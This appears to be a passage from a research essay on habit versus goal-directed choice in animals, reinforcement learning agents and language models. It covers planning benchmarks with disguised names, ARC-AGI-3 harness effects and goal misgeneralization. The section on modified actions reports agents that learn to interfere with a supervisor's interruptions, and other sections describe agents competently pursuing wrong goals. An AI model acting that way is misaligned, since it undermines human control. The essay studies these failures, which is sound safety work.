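Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, used a two-step task with reversing transitions to train a network, building on the 2022 model in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*. Their idea is that habits are a compressed summary of what an agent usually does. The agent has two networks with memory. A default network proposes an action, and a control network can override it. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

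expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

Here π₀ is the default policy and π is the policy the agent follows. The term L(π₀) measures how complicated the default policy is, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from it. The number λ sets the weight of both terms relative to reward. The agent therefore does best if a simple default covers most situations and the control network overrides it only when the extra reward outweighs the penalty for departing from it.

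With carefully chosen settings, the control network showed the planning pattern and the default network showed the model-free one, though this division wasn't built in. With many other settings, both networks showed a mixture of the two patterns, and either pattern could appear in either network. As in the mice, varied transitions didn't reliably produce a planner.

The reversals in this task also came with a cue, unlike those the mice faced. The network could therefore learn one set of responses for each cue, as Turner and Balleine's rats did with their levers, without working out from experience where its actions now led. This makes the control network's planning pattern weaker evidence that it predicts outcomes than it would have been with hidden reversals.

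In a navigation task with the same model, a cue showed which of two places the agent should go to, and one place was the goal more often than the other. The full agent could reach either place. When the researchers removed the control network, the default network always went to the more common goal. Varying the goal had taught the full agent to respond to it, but the default network, the simpler part of the agent, had learned to ignore the cue because it could usually succeed without it. People who favour varied goals may therefore also need to make each goal equally common.

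Long training had a similar effect when the researchers broke the link between an action and its reward. An agent that had trained only briefly soon stopped taking the action. An agent that had trained longer took more time to stop, because its default network had copied the action and its control network was penalized for departing from it. Rats also take longer to stop after longer training.

### Keeping an ability and creating one

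Rats start out choosing by consequences, and they can do so again after a habit has formed. Bouton describes rats that pressed a lever by habit in the chamber where they had practised, but responded to devaluation when tested in a different one. Unexpected food could also restore their sensitivity to devaluation. Practice had not erased what the rats knew about their action.

A plain Q-learner has no such knowledge. A second lever or an unreliable cue can keep a rat choosing by consequences, but the rat already has that ability and a network would have to acquire it. So we can't conclude from the rat's behavior that similar training would make a network start choosing by consequences.

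Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, built that ability into a simulated robot. Its habitual system responds only to what the robot sees. Its goal-directed system also receives an image of the goal, and searches for an intention that it predicts will lead to a matching view. This robot is more like the rat, because it has two ways of choosing and training could favour either one. To favour the goal-directed system, the animal results suggest giving different actions different outcomes and keeping rewards somewhat unpredictable. Adding actions that all lead to the same reward would probably help less.

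The findings about cues apply even to agents without a planner, as the sceptics predict in their argument about lookup tables. A network can store a response to each visible signal, as the rats did.

Habits that imitate planning are an even greater concern in networks than in animals. Akam and colleagues expect these habits to appear only after long experience, because a learner has to go through many reversals before it can notice what the reversals have in common. People usually do about 200 trials of the original two-step task, while the mice did an average of 576 a day for weeks. Reinforcement learning agents often train for millions of steps, so they have far more opportunity to learn a stored response for every hidden condition their designers varied.

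## Language-model agents with renamed, changed or unexplained actions

Animals and reinforcement learning agents form habits by practising a task, but a language model may bring habits to a task it has never tried, because its training text described many similar ones. Its actions are words or tool calls, which are commands that run a program by name. A model that writes "unstack" when one block sits on another may be using what its instructions explain about unstacking, or may just be continuing a familiar kind of text.

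Renaming the actions helps to separate these explanations. In the two-state environment, the instructions could call Stay "attack" and Go "feast", and explain that feasting leads to state 2. The effects stay the same, so renaming should worsen the choices of a model that relies on familiar names, but not those of a model that works from the described effects. Because the instructions describe every effect, the model doesn't need to experiment first, as an agent with hidden wiring would.

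### Stacking blocks under the name "overcome"

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) took this idea from Mystery, a planning problem that Drew McDermott had disguised with unrelated words, and applied it to Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. Picking up a block became "attack", unstacking became "feast", stacking became "overcome", and an empty hand became "harmony". Another version used random letters and digits instead of misleading words. A conventional planning program ignores the names, so it treats all the versions as the same problem.

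They were very different problems for early language models. A follow-up from May 2023, also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks with the ordinary names, one with the misleading names and none with the random ones. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, reports that GPT-4 did slightly better with the changed names, solving 26 of 600 tasks with misleading names and 12 with random ones. It concludes that the model's success with ordinary names probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning.

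In 2024, OpenAI released the o1 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), these models solved about two-fifths of the tasks with misleading names, while a conventional planner solved all of them.

An experiment in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) comes closest to showing a habit. Researchers trained a language model to plan in several environments, including Blocksworld with its ordinary names. When the names were disguised, the model produced no valid plans. It tended to ignore the new instructions and write the original Blocksworld actions, which were no longer available. It did this even when the researchers gave it the first step of the plan in the new vocabulary.

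### Newer models lose less when the names change

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder version of the test, with 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight environments, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The disguised versions replaced the names of all actions, objects and relationships with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

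| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The early finding that performance collapses is therefore out of date, at least for random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with them as the conventional planner, and companies have released stronger models since. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test misleading names, which could be harder because a familiar word may lead the model to use an action incorrectly.

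A model might still succeed by recognizing a disguised problem and recalling how to solve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognized four of the environments, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never recognized the other four. Disguising the environments reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized environments and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been much larger in the environments it didn't recognize.

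Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote far more reasoning for the disguised tasks than for those with meaningful names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). This resembles the account by Keramati and colleagues, in which an animal deliberates when its stored scores aren't good enough to settle the choice. However, the model may have used some of the extra text to keep track of meaningless strings.

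These tests cover more of the definition of consequence-based choice than the CREATE tool experiments did. The model has to use both the instructions, which describe what each action does, and the goal, which differs between tasks. But one stored recipe may work for many goals. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. That recipe works for any arrangement of stacks, and a model could have learned it from text. The model still has to translate the recipe into the disguised actions, which the model trained on ordinary names in 2024 couldn't do.

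### Training with random function names

Researchers can rename actions at test time to see what a model relies on, or during training to change what it relies on. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) renamed them during training for small models that choose functions, which are tools with a name, a set of inputs and a written description. Given a user's request and a list of functions, the model should write the correct call, or no call if none of the functions fits.

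Function and input names can mislead a model because programmers use them inconsistently. A function called fetch_data might read a company's database in the training examples but contact an outside service at test. An input called timeout might take a number of seconds in one program and the text "10s" in another. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, the performance of xLAM-1B-fc, an existing model, dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

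Function masking gives functions and their inputs random names in the training examples and changes the correct answers to match. The model can then find the right function only by reading the descriptions. Models trained this way, called Hammer, lost much less performance than other models when the test hid the names in the same way.

Lin and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on the same examples, but masked a different share of the examples for each copy. Heavy masking slowed learning on the kind of task the copies were trained on, while more masking improved results on a different collection of tasks. Since the copies differed only in the masking, this is direct evidence that randomizing names changes what a model learns to use.

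A comparison of larger models supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret, because one model had extra training data. Hammer and xLAM each have a version with about 7 billion weights, built from the same DeepSeek coding model and trained on the same 60,000 examples. Across five sets of tests, the Hammer version averaged 74.9 for choosing the right function and filling in its inputs, against 67.7 for xLAM. Hammer also trained on 7,500 examples from which the researchers had removed the right function, so that the correct answer was to call nothing.

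These extra examples are a simple form of random availability. Lin and colleagues added them because training small models to choose functions had made them worse at detecting when none was suitable. Adding too many made the models worse at calling functions. The best share was about 10% of the training examples.

This supports the first view up to a point. Once names carry no information, training pushes the model to rely on the description of what each function does. Headless-AD also trained with random labels, but it had no descriptions. Sceptics can argue that Hammer still chooses by habit, only now based on descriptions instead of names. It might be matching words in the request to words in the description, which is often enough to pick a function without predicting anything.

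### Changing the description and leaving the tool alone

Researchers can test how a tool's description affects a model's choices by editing the description and leaving the tool unchanged. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits made GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often as they did with the original description. Most of the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all of them are now old.

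Such a large shift could come from choosing by expected consequences, even though it looks like a response to wording. A model that has never used a tool has only the description to predict what the tool will do. If an edit adds a claim that the tool is faster or more accurate, a model that chooses by expected consequences should pick it more often, even if the claim is false.

A fairer test would first let the model use two tools until it had seen that they return the same results. The experimenter would then add praise to one tool's description. A model that chooses by consequences should give the praise little weight, because it has better evidence from using the tools. If its choices still shifted sharply towards the praised tool, the wording would be triggering them.

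### Games that state neither rules nor goal

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) removes descriptions of the actions. Its puzzle games test whether an agent can discover what its actions do and what its goal is. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, its actions may include pressing any of up to five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't explain what winning involves.

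Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. Knowledge of the rules carries over between levels, but a sequence of moves that solves one level won't solve the next. In Darkroom, by contrast, an agent could repeat a sequence of moves once it had found the goal by chance. The designers also avoided resemblances to existing video games and checked that random play didn't get past any level after the first, even with a million moves.

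The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player needed and a is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops an attempt that uses five times the human number. This makes the test hard for an agent that keeps trying actions until one happens to work.

When the games came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, although it could solve 231 disguised planning tasks when the rules were written down. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the main difficulty had become finding out what the actions did, rather than planning with actions that were already described.

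The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models also scored below 1%. In one common error, the model identified what an action did in one place but failed to work out the general rule. In another, it treated the game as a familiar one from its training data. This resembles the habit of the 2024 planner that kept writing ordinary Blocksworld actions.

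Scores then rose quickly. They depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the model each new screen and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives all models the same simple interface and carries forward any notes they write. A provider adapter uses a company's own features for keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarizing long conversations.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
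| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the later scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from the results ARC Prize released on December 4. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The harness was presumably the provider adapter, because the model's standard score is much lower.

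The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is a large improvement in two months. Many news reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. On 96% of levels, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human who finished the level, when run in the provider adapter at maximum reasoning effort.

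### What the model keeps between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness had such a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still read its recent moves and the short notes it had written with them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

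If the model worked out that clicking a red cell rotates a wall but didn't write this in its notes, it had to work it out again on the next move. Eventually it could lose access to the moves that had revealed the rule. This put it in much the same position as the agent with two buttons, no light and no memory.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI reports a score only for both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

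Astra's results complicate this. It scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. At the "none" setting, it should have little private reasoning to keep, so a good summary of earlier moves may matter more than the reasoning itself. The standard harness is also unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI trains them with their earlier reasoning still available.

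Other harnesses help the model plan as well as remember. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with this harness. That score is slightly inflated, because when a game scored below 80 the researchers reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% in the official harness, could evidently build a usable world model when the software led it to.

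A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. The ARC Prize Foundation describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Scores on the public games are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than scores on the games that ARC Prize keeps private. All the percentages in the table are from private games.

### Do the models choose by predicted consequences?

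Astra's notes are the best evidence of what it learned from its moves. In one game, they listed each control's location and effect, then gave an ordered plan, such as extending one mechanism and then shortening another. An agent that had only learned which buttons lead to reward would not need such a record. The Headless-AD study had no comparable evidence of what its network had learned.

In a different harness, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own planning tools. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and then modelled how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. An agent that works this way is a planner in the full sense. The evidence of planning is weaker for the standard harness, where a model could write accurate notes without relying on them.

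Researchers could test this by editing the notes between moves. If Astra has recorded that one cell rotates a wall and another shortens it, they could swap the two entries. A model that uses its notes to reach outcomes should click the wrong cell, see an unexpected result and correct the entry.

ARC-AGI-3 also lacks a test of outcome devaluation, since winning never loses its value partway through a game. An experimenter could let a language model finish three levels and then tell it, with one extra sentence in the prompt, that the goal is now to reach a position it had previously avoided. Its first few moves would show whether it could apply what it had learned about its actions to the new goal.

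### Ability and its cause

These results leave little doubt that, by December 2026, several models could work out unexplained actions and win unfamiliar games in about as many moves as people need. They don't show that training with randomized actions gave the models this ability, because developers disclose little about training and several other explanations fit the same scores.

A model might do well because it has practised on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model generate and solve new puzzles in the style of a test, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The developer could repeat this until the practice puzzles covered most of the test. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the earlier tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in those puzzles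 although the prompt never gave the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

Another possible explanation is training in reasoning, which Corrêa and colleagues think probably accounts for the jump from GPT-4.1, which solved no disguised tasks, to GPT-5, which solved 152. Better use of context may also matter. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. None of its weights were trained on the test games, and it reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many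 design and training choices.

Even full disclosure might not settle which of the three views is right. People give language models very different tasks, tools and instructions, so training that resembles ordinary use varies the goals along with the actions. The first and third views predict the same results for an agent trained this way. The sceptics' prediction depends on how similar these games are to the training, which nobody outside the companies can measure.

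The masking experiment in *Hammer* suggests a way to isolate what causes consequence-based choice. Researchers could train three copies of one open model on simple games. The first would always have the same controls and goal, the second would have its controls shuffled in every game, and the third would keep the same controls but get a new goal in every game. All three would then play unfamiliar games in the same harness, with a change of goal announced halfway through. If shuffled controls are enough to produce consequence-based choice, the second copy should switch to the new goal as readily as the third.

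## What this means for making AI systems more or less goal-directed

The proposed experiment with three copies of a model separates how flexibly a system reaches an outcome from which outcome it pursues. Training can shape both. Changing an agent's actions affects its flexibility, but if the designer changes nothing else, the agent may become very good at reaching the wrong outcome.

Suppose an agent plays a game in which it has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. In each episode it can use only a random half of its moves, so it sometimes has to climb where it would otherwise jump. The agent may learn many ways to go right without pursuing the coin, because heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earn the same reward in every training level, whichever moves are available. If the designer later puts the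 coin halfway along, an agent that heads for the right-hand end will run past it, and its varied training will help it get past the obstacles on the way to the end.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that an agent trained under it may pursue the wrong goal in other environments. On the third view, an agent trained with changing actions will adapt only for its trained goal. As with the coin, that goal may not be the one the designer intended.

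### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with an ordinary, fixed set of moves. They used CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

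This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. It happened in CoinRun even though the reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is already a poor stand-in for what they want.

A further test makes it doubtful that the agent was pursuing a place at all. The agent had one network for choosing moves and another for estimating future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin didn't clearly change them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept moving right. It was leaving the place where its own estimates were highest, so it may simply have had a habit of moving right. "Goal"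 in this research describes what behaviour looks like from outside, and doesn't imply that the agent predicts outcomes.

An agent pursuing the wrong goal can look just as purposeful as one pursuing the right goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path through a small grid was explained by the pursuit of some goal rather than by an unoptimized policy. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's actual position and the same for a path to its former position. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost elsewhere.

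In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, but when keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that had to reach a goal square on a map. The model picked up a useless key in 17% of attempts. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, it collected the key in 67% of attempts.

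### Moving the coin

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location.

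Rare exceptions may not be enough because they hardly affect the average reward. If the cheese is out of its corner in one level in a thousand, an agent that always goes to the corner still earns about 99.9% of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the exceptions have to be under domain randomization with a fixed mixture of levels. In two of the three games tested, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were exceptions, while in the third, 1% was enough.

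They also tried training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so this method keeps training it on the exceptions. In the game with the cheese, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were exceptions. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level. When the researchers had to estimate that reward from experience, one version did worse than domain randomization in the game with keys and chests.

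All of this assumes that the designer can produce levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different actions, and can reward the agent correctly there. However, *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that found the coin after learning from the new levels without seeing any rewards in them. It's also hard to guess which wrong goal to guard against. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents on pairs of coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more.

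### For and against choosing by consequences

One argument for making AI systems choose by consequences is that habits can fail, as the Q-learner's did when Up stopped giving a reward. A planner is also easier to redirect, because the designer only has to tell it about the new reward.

There may be pressure towards goal-directed systems whether or not designers want them. An agent that would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A can end up with what it started with and less money. According to coherence arguments like this one, an agent whose choices are inconsistent loses by its own standards. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the relevance of these arguments to advanced AI against Rohin Shah, who had denied that they show such AI will be goal-directed. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, discusses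 the alternative of building AI that isn't goal-directed. Even if Grace is right, the pressure doesn't guarantee goal-directed systems, since a plain Q-learner doesn't gain a planner by losing reward.

Opponents can reply that redirecting a system works only if the designer can change the goal it actually pursues. Telling the CoinRun agent that coins had become worthless wouldn't have stopped it from going right. Retraining may not fully replace an old goal either. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to reach one object and then another, for 3 million steps each. After the second stage, the agents often stayed attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them.

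The case for habit-like systems is that their behaviour is easier to predict. If a system has a fixed response to a situation, someone who has seen that response can expect it again, even if its consequences have changed. Such a system also doesn't compare ways of reaching a goal when it acts, so it is less likely to find one that nobody foresaw. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that would use unsafe or unethical means to reach a long-term goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

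Supporters of consequence-based systems answer that habits are predictable only in situations where someone has tested them. Few people would have guessed that agents playing Pong were tracking the opponent's paddle. A system that can't foresee harm will also keep doing what used to be safe after it becomes harmful. And if trial and error during training finds an unforeseen route to reward, the agent can store that route as a habit and repeat it without predicting anything.

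This last reply seems right, and it means a designer can't judge the risk only from how the finished agent chooses. The learning rule also matters, because it determines what training selects for.

### When something changes the agent's action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action may be changed before it takes effect, for example by a safety constraint, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. The paper calls such a problem a modified-action Markov decision process. Execution noise is the special case in which the change is random.

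Suppose a worn motor in state 2 turns four out of five Ups into Downs. Going now earns 0.7 every two steps, while staying earns 1.0. The agent sees which action took effect and updates that action's score. Up still gives a reward of 1 whenever it takes effect, so its score doesn't fall. Q-learning bases the score for Go on the highest score in state 2, as if the agent could rely on Up. The scores settle at 7.37 for Go and 7.13 for Stay, just as they would with a working motor, so the agent keeps choosing Go.

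Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores modifications in this way as long as every action keeps taking effect occasionally in every state. It learns the policy that would be best if nothing interfered. They compare it with three other learning rules, two of which are versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that uses the score of one particular next action instead of the highest score. The last column applies each rule to the worn motor.

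| Learning rule | What it learns from | Does it take modifications into account? | Choice in state 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | The highest score in the next state | No | Go |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action the policy would choose | No | Go |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that takes effect | Yes, for later actions but not the current one | Stay |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of whole policies | Yes | Stay |

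Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. They don't need to represent the motor, because a worn motor lowers the total reward of any policy that relies on it. The finished policy can still give a fixed response to each state.

Earlier researchers suspected that whether a rule takes modifications into account depends on whether it learns about the policy the agent is currently following. Both versions of Sarsa learn about that policy, but only one takes modifications into account.

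Neither kind of rule is safer in every case. In one simulation, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two rules learned to avoid it. In another, where a supervisor could interrupt the agent, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the supervisor's control alone, while the other two learned to interfere with it. A designer may want an agent that doesn't interfere with supervision but does avoid damage to itself, and no rule in the table provides both.

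The designer can sometimes get both by choosing which action the agent records. If the agent with the worn motor records the Up it chose instead of the Down that took effect, the fault becomes part of the environment. Q-learning's score for Go then falls to 4.73, below the 5.00 for Stay, so the agent now chooses Stay even though the noise and the learning rule haven't changed. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, and not on the policy as a whole.

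The proofs cover only agents with a table of scores, and the simulations are tiny, so we can't assume that large networks will divide as neatly between choosing by consequences and choosing by habit.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A designer who wants more or less goal-directedness needs some way to measure it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which asks how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They consider a range of model agents, from random to perfect, that pursue the goal with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the score is

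MEG = average of log(probability of the chosen action under the best-fitting model) − log(1 / number of actions)

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, so with natural logarithms the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. The second is log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG for cheese is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

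Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor has learned to step right. If the coin is always on the right, the agent's MEG is 0.69 for both the coin and the right-hand end. If the coin is equally likely to be on either side, the agent's MEG stays at 0.69 for the right-hand end but drops to 0 for the coin. MEG can therefore detect a wrong goal, but only if someone moves the coin and thinks to test the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

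MEG can't distinguish habits from consequence-based choice in a familiar environment, because it depends only on what the agent does. A lookup table and a planner that act alike get the same score. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to run a devaluation test and measure each one's MEG for the new reward.

Everitt and colleagues measure something else, which is how fully a language model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

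(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model scores 0.75 if it builds a 17 cm tower when it could have built one of 18 cm and random choices would give 14 cm. The researchers find out what a model could do by testing it on parts of the task separately. In one task, the model must pick the two tallest blocks using a ruler that gives slightly different readings each time. Models took fewer readings when building a tower than when measuring a block was their only job, and often built a worse tower as a result. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

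This score measures effort. Everitt and colleagues also considered counting how many readings a model takes, but they note that models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action, so a high count might reflect habit instead of persistence.

Neither paper reports a comparison of agents before and after training with randomized actions. Everitt and colleagues replaced 20% of the models' actions with random ones in some tasks, but only during testing. MacDermott and colleagues made policies act randomly 10% to 90% of the time, and MEG fell towards 0 as the randomness increased. Anyone who makes the comparison should switch off the random actions while measuring, because they could lower the score. Both agents should also be tested on the same task, because MEG falls when a goal becomes easier to reach, even for a perfect policy.

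Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just food, and its score depends on which of these goals the experimenter specifies. They conclude that the measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but it matters less when comparing two agents on the same goals. Looking inside a system could narrow down its possible goals. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map and some planned moves from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both.

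### Choices for a designer

The first five rows of the table are for designers who want more outcome-driven behaviour, and the last two are for designers who want less.

| Choice | Likely effect | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the goal in different places, so that shortcuts such as "go right" fail | The agent is more likely to pursue the intended goal | Good in several small games, though the amount of variety needed differs |
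| Change the goal between episodes, show it to the agent and include goals that take several steps | Choices follow what outcomes are now worth | Proofs that competent agents must have information about effects; no direct comparison with changing actions |
| Relabel actions and give the agent memory | It copes when its controls change | Good for a familiar goal; untested after a change of goal |
| Make actions randomly available | It copes with missing actions and some new ones | Good for new actions similar to old ones; weak for reasoning from outcomes |
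| Have the agent use a world model when it chooses | It can respond to new rewards without practice | Clear in simple planners, but several agents with models failed to adapt |
| Keep the goal and actions fixed, and make rewards predictable | Habits are more likely | Moderate in rats; a plain Q-learner forms habits anyway |
| Use a learning rule that ignores modified actions | The agent doesn't learn to resist constraints, but doesn't avoid damage to itself either | Proofs for agents with tables, and tiny simulations |

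Another way to make an agent's behaviour less outcome-driven is to penalize it for departing from a trusted policy. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the trusted policy is only an imitation.

Varying the actions widely while keeping the goal in one place is probably the riskiest combination. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning that making a system more capable in new situations, without making sure it has the right goal, could make outcomes worse. A designer who wants flexibility should therefore move the goal as well as change the controls. It may be best to do this from the start, since Brown and Young found that an agent can keep pursuing what it learned to pursue early in training even after the reward changes.
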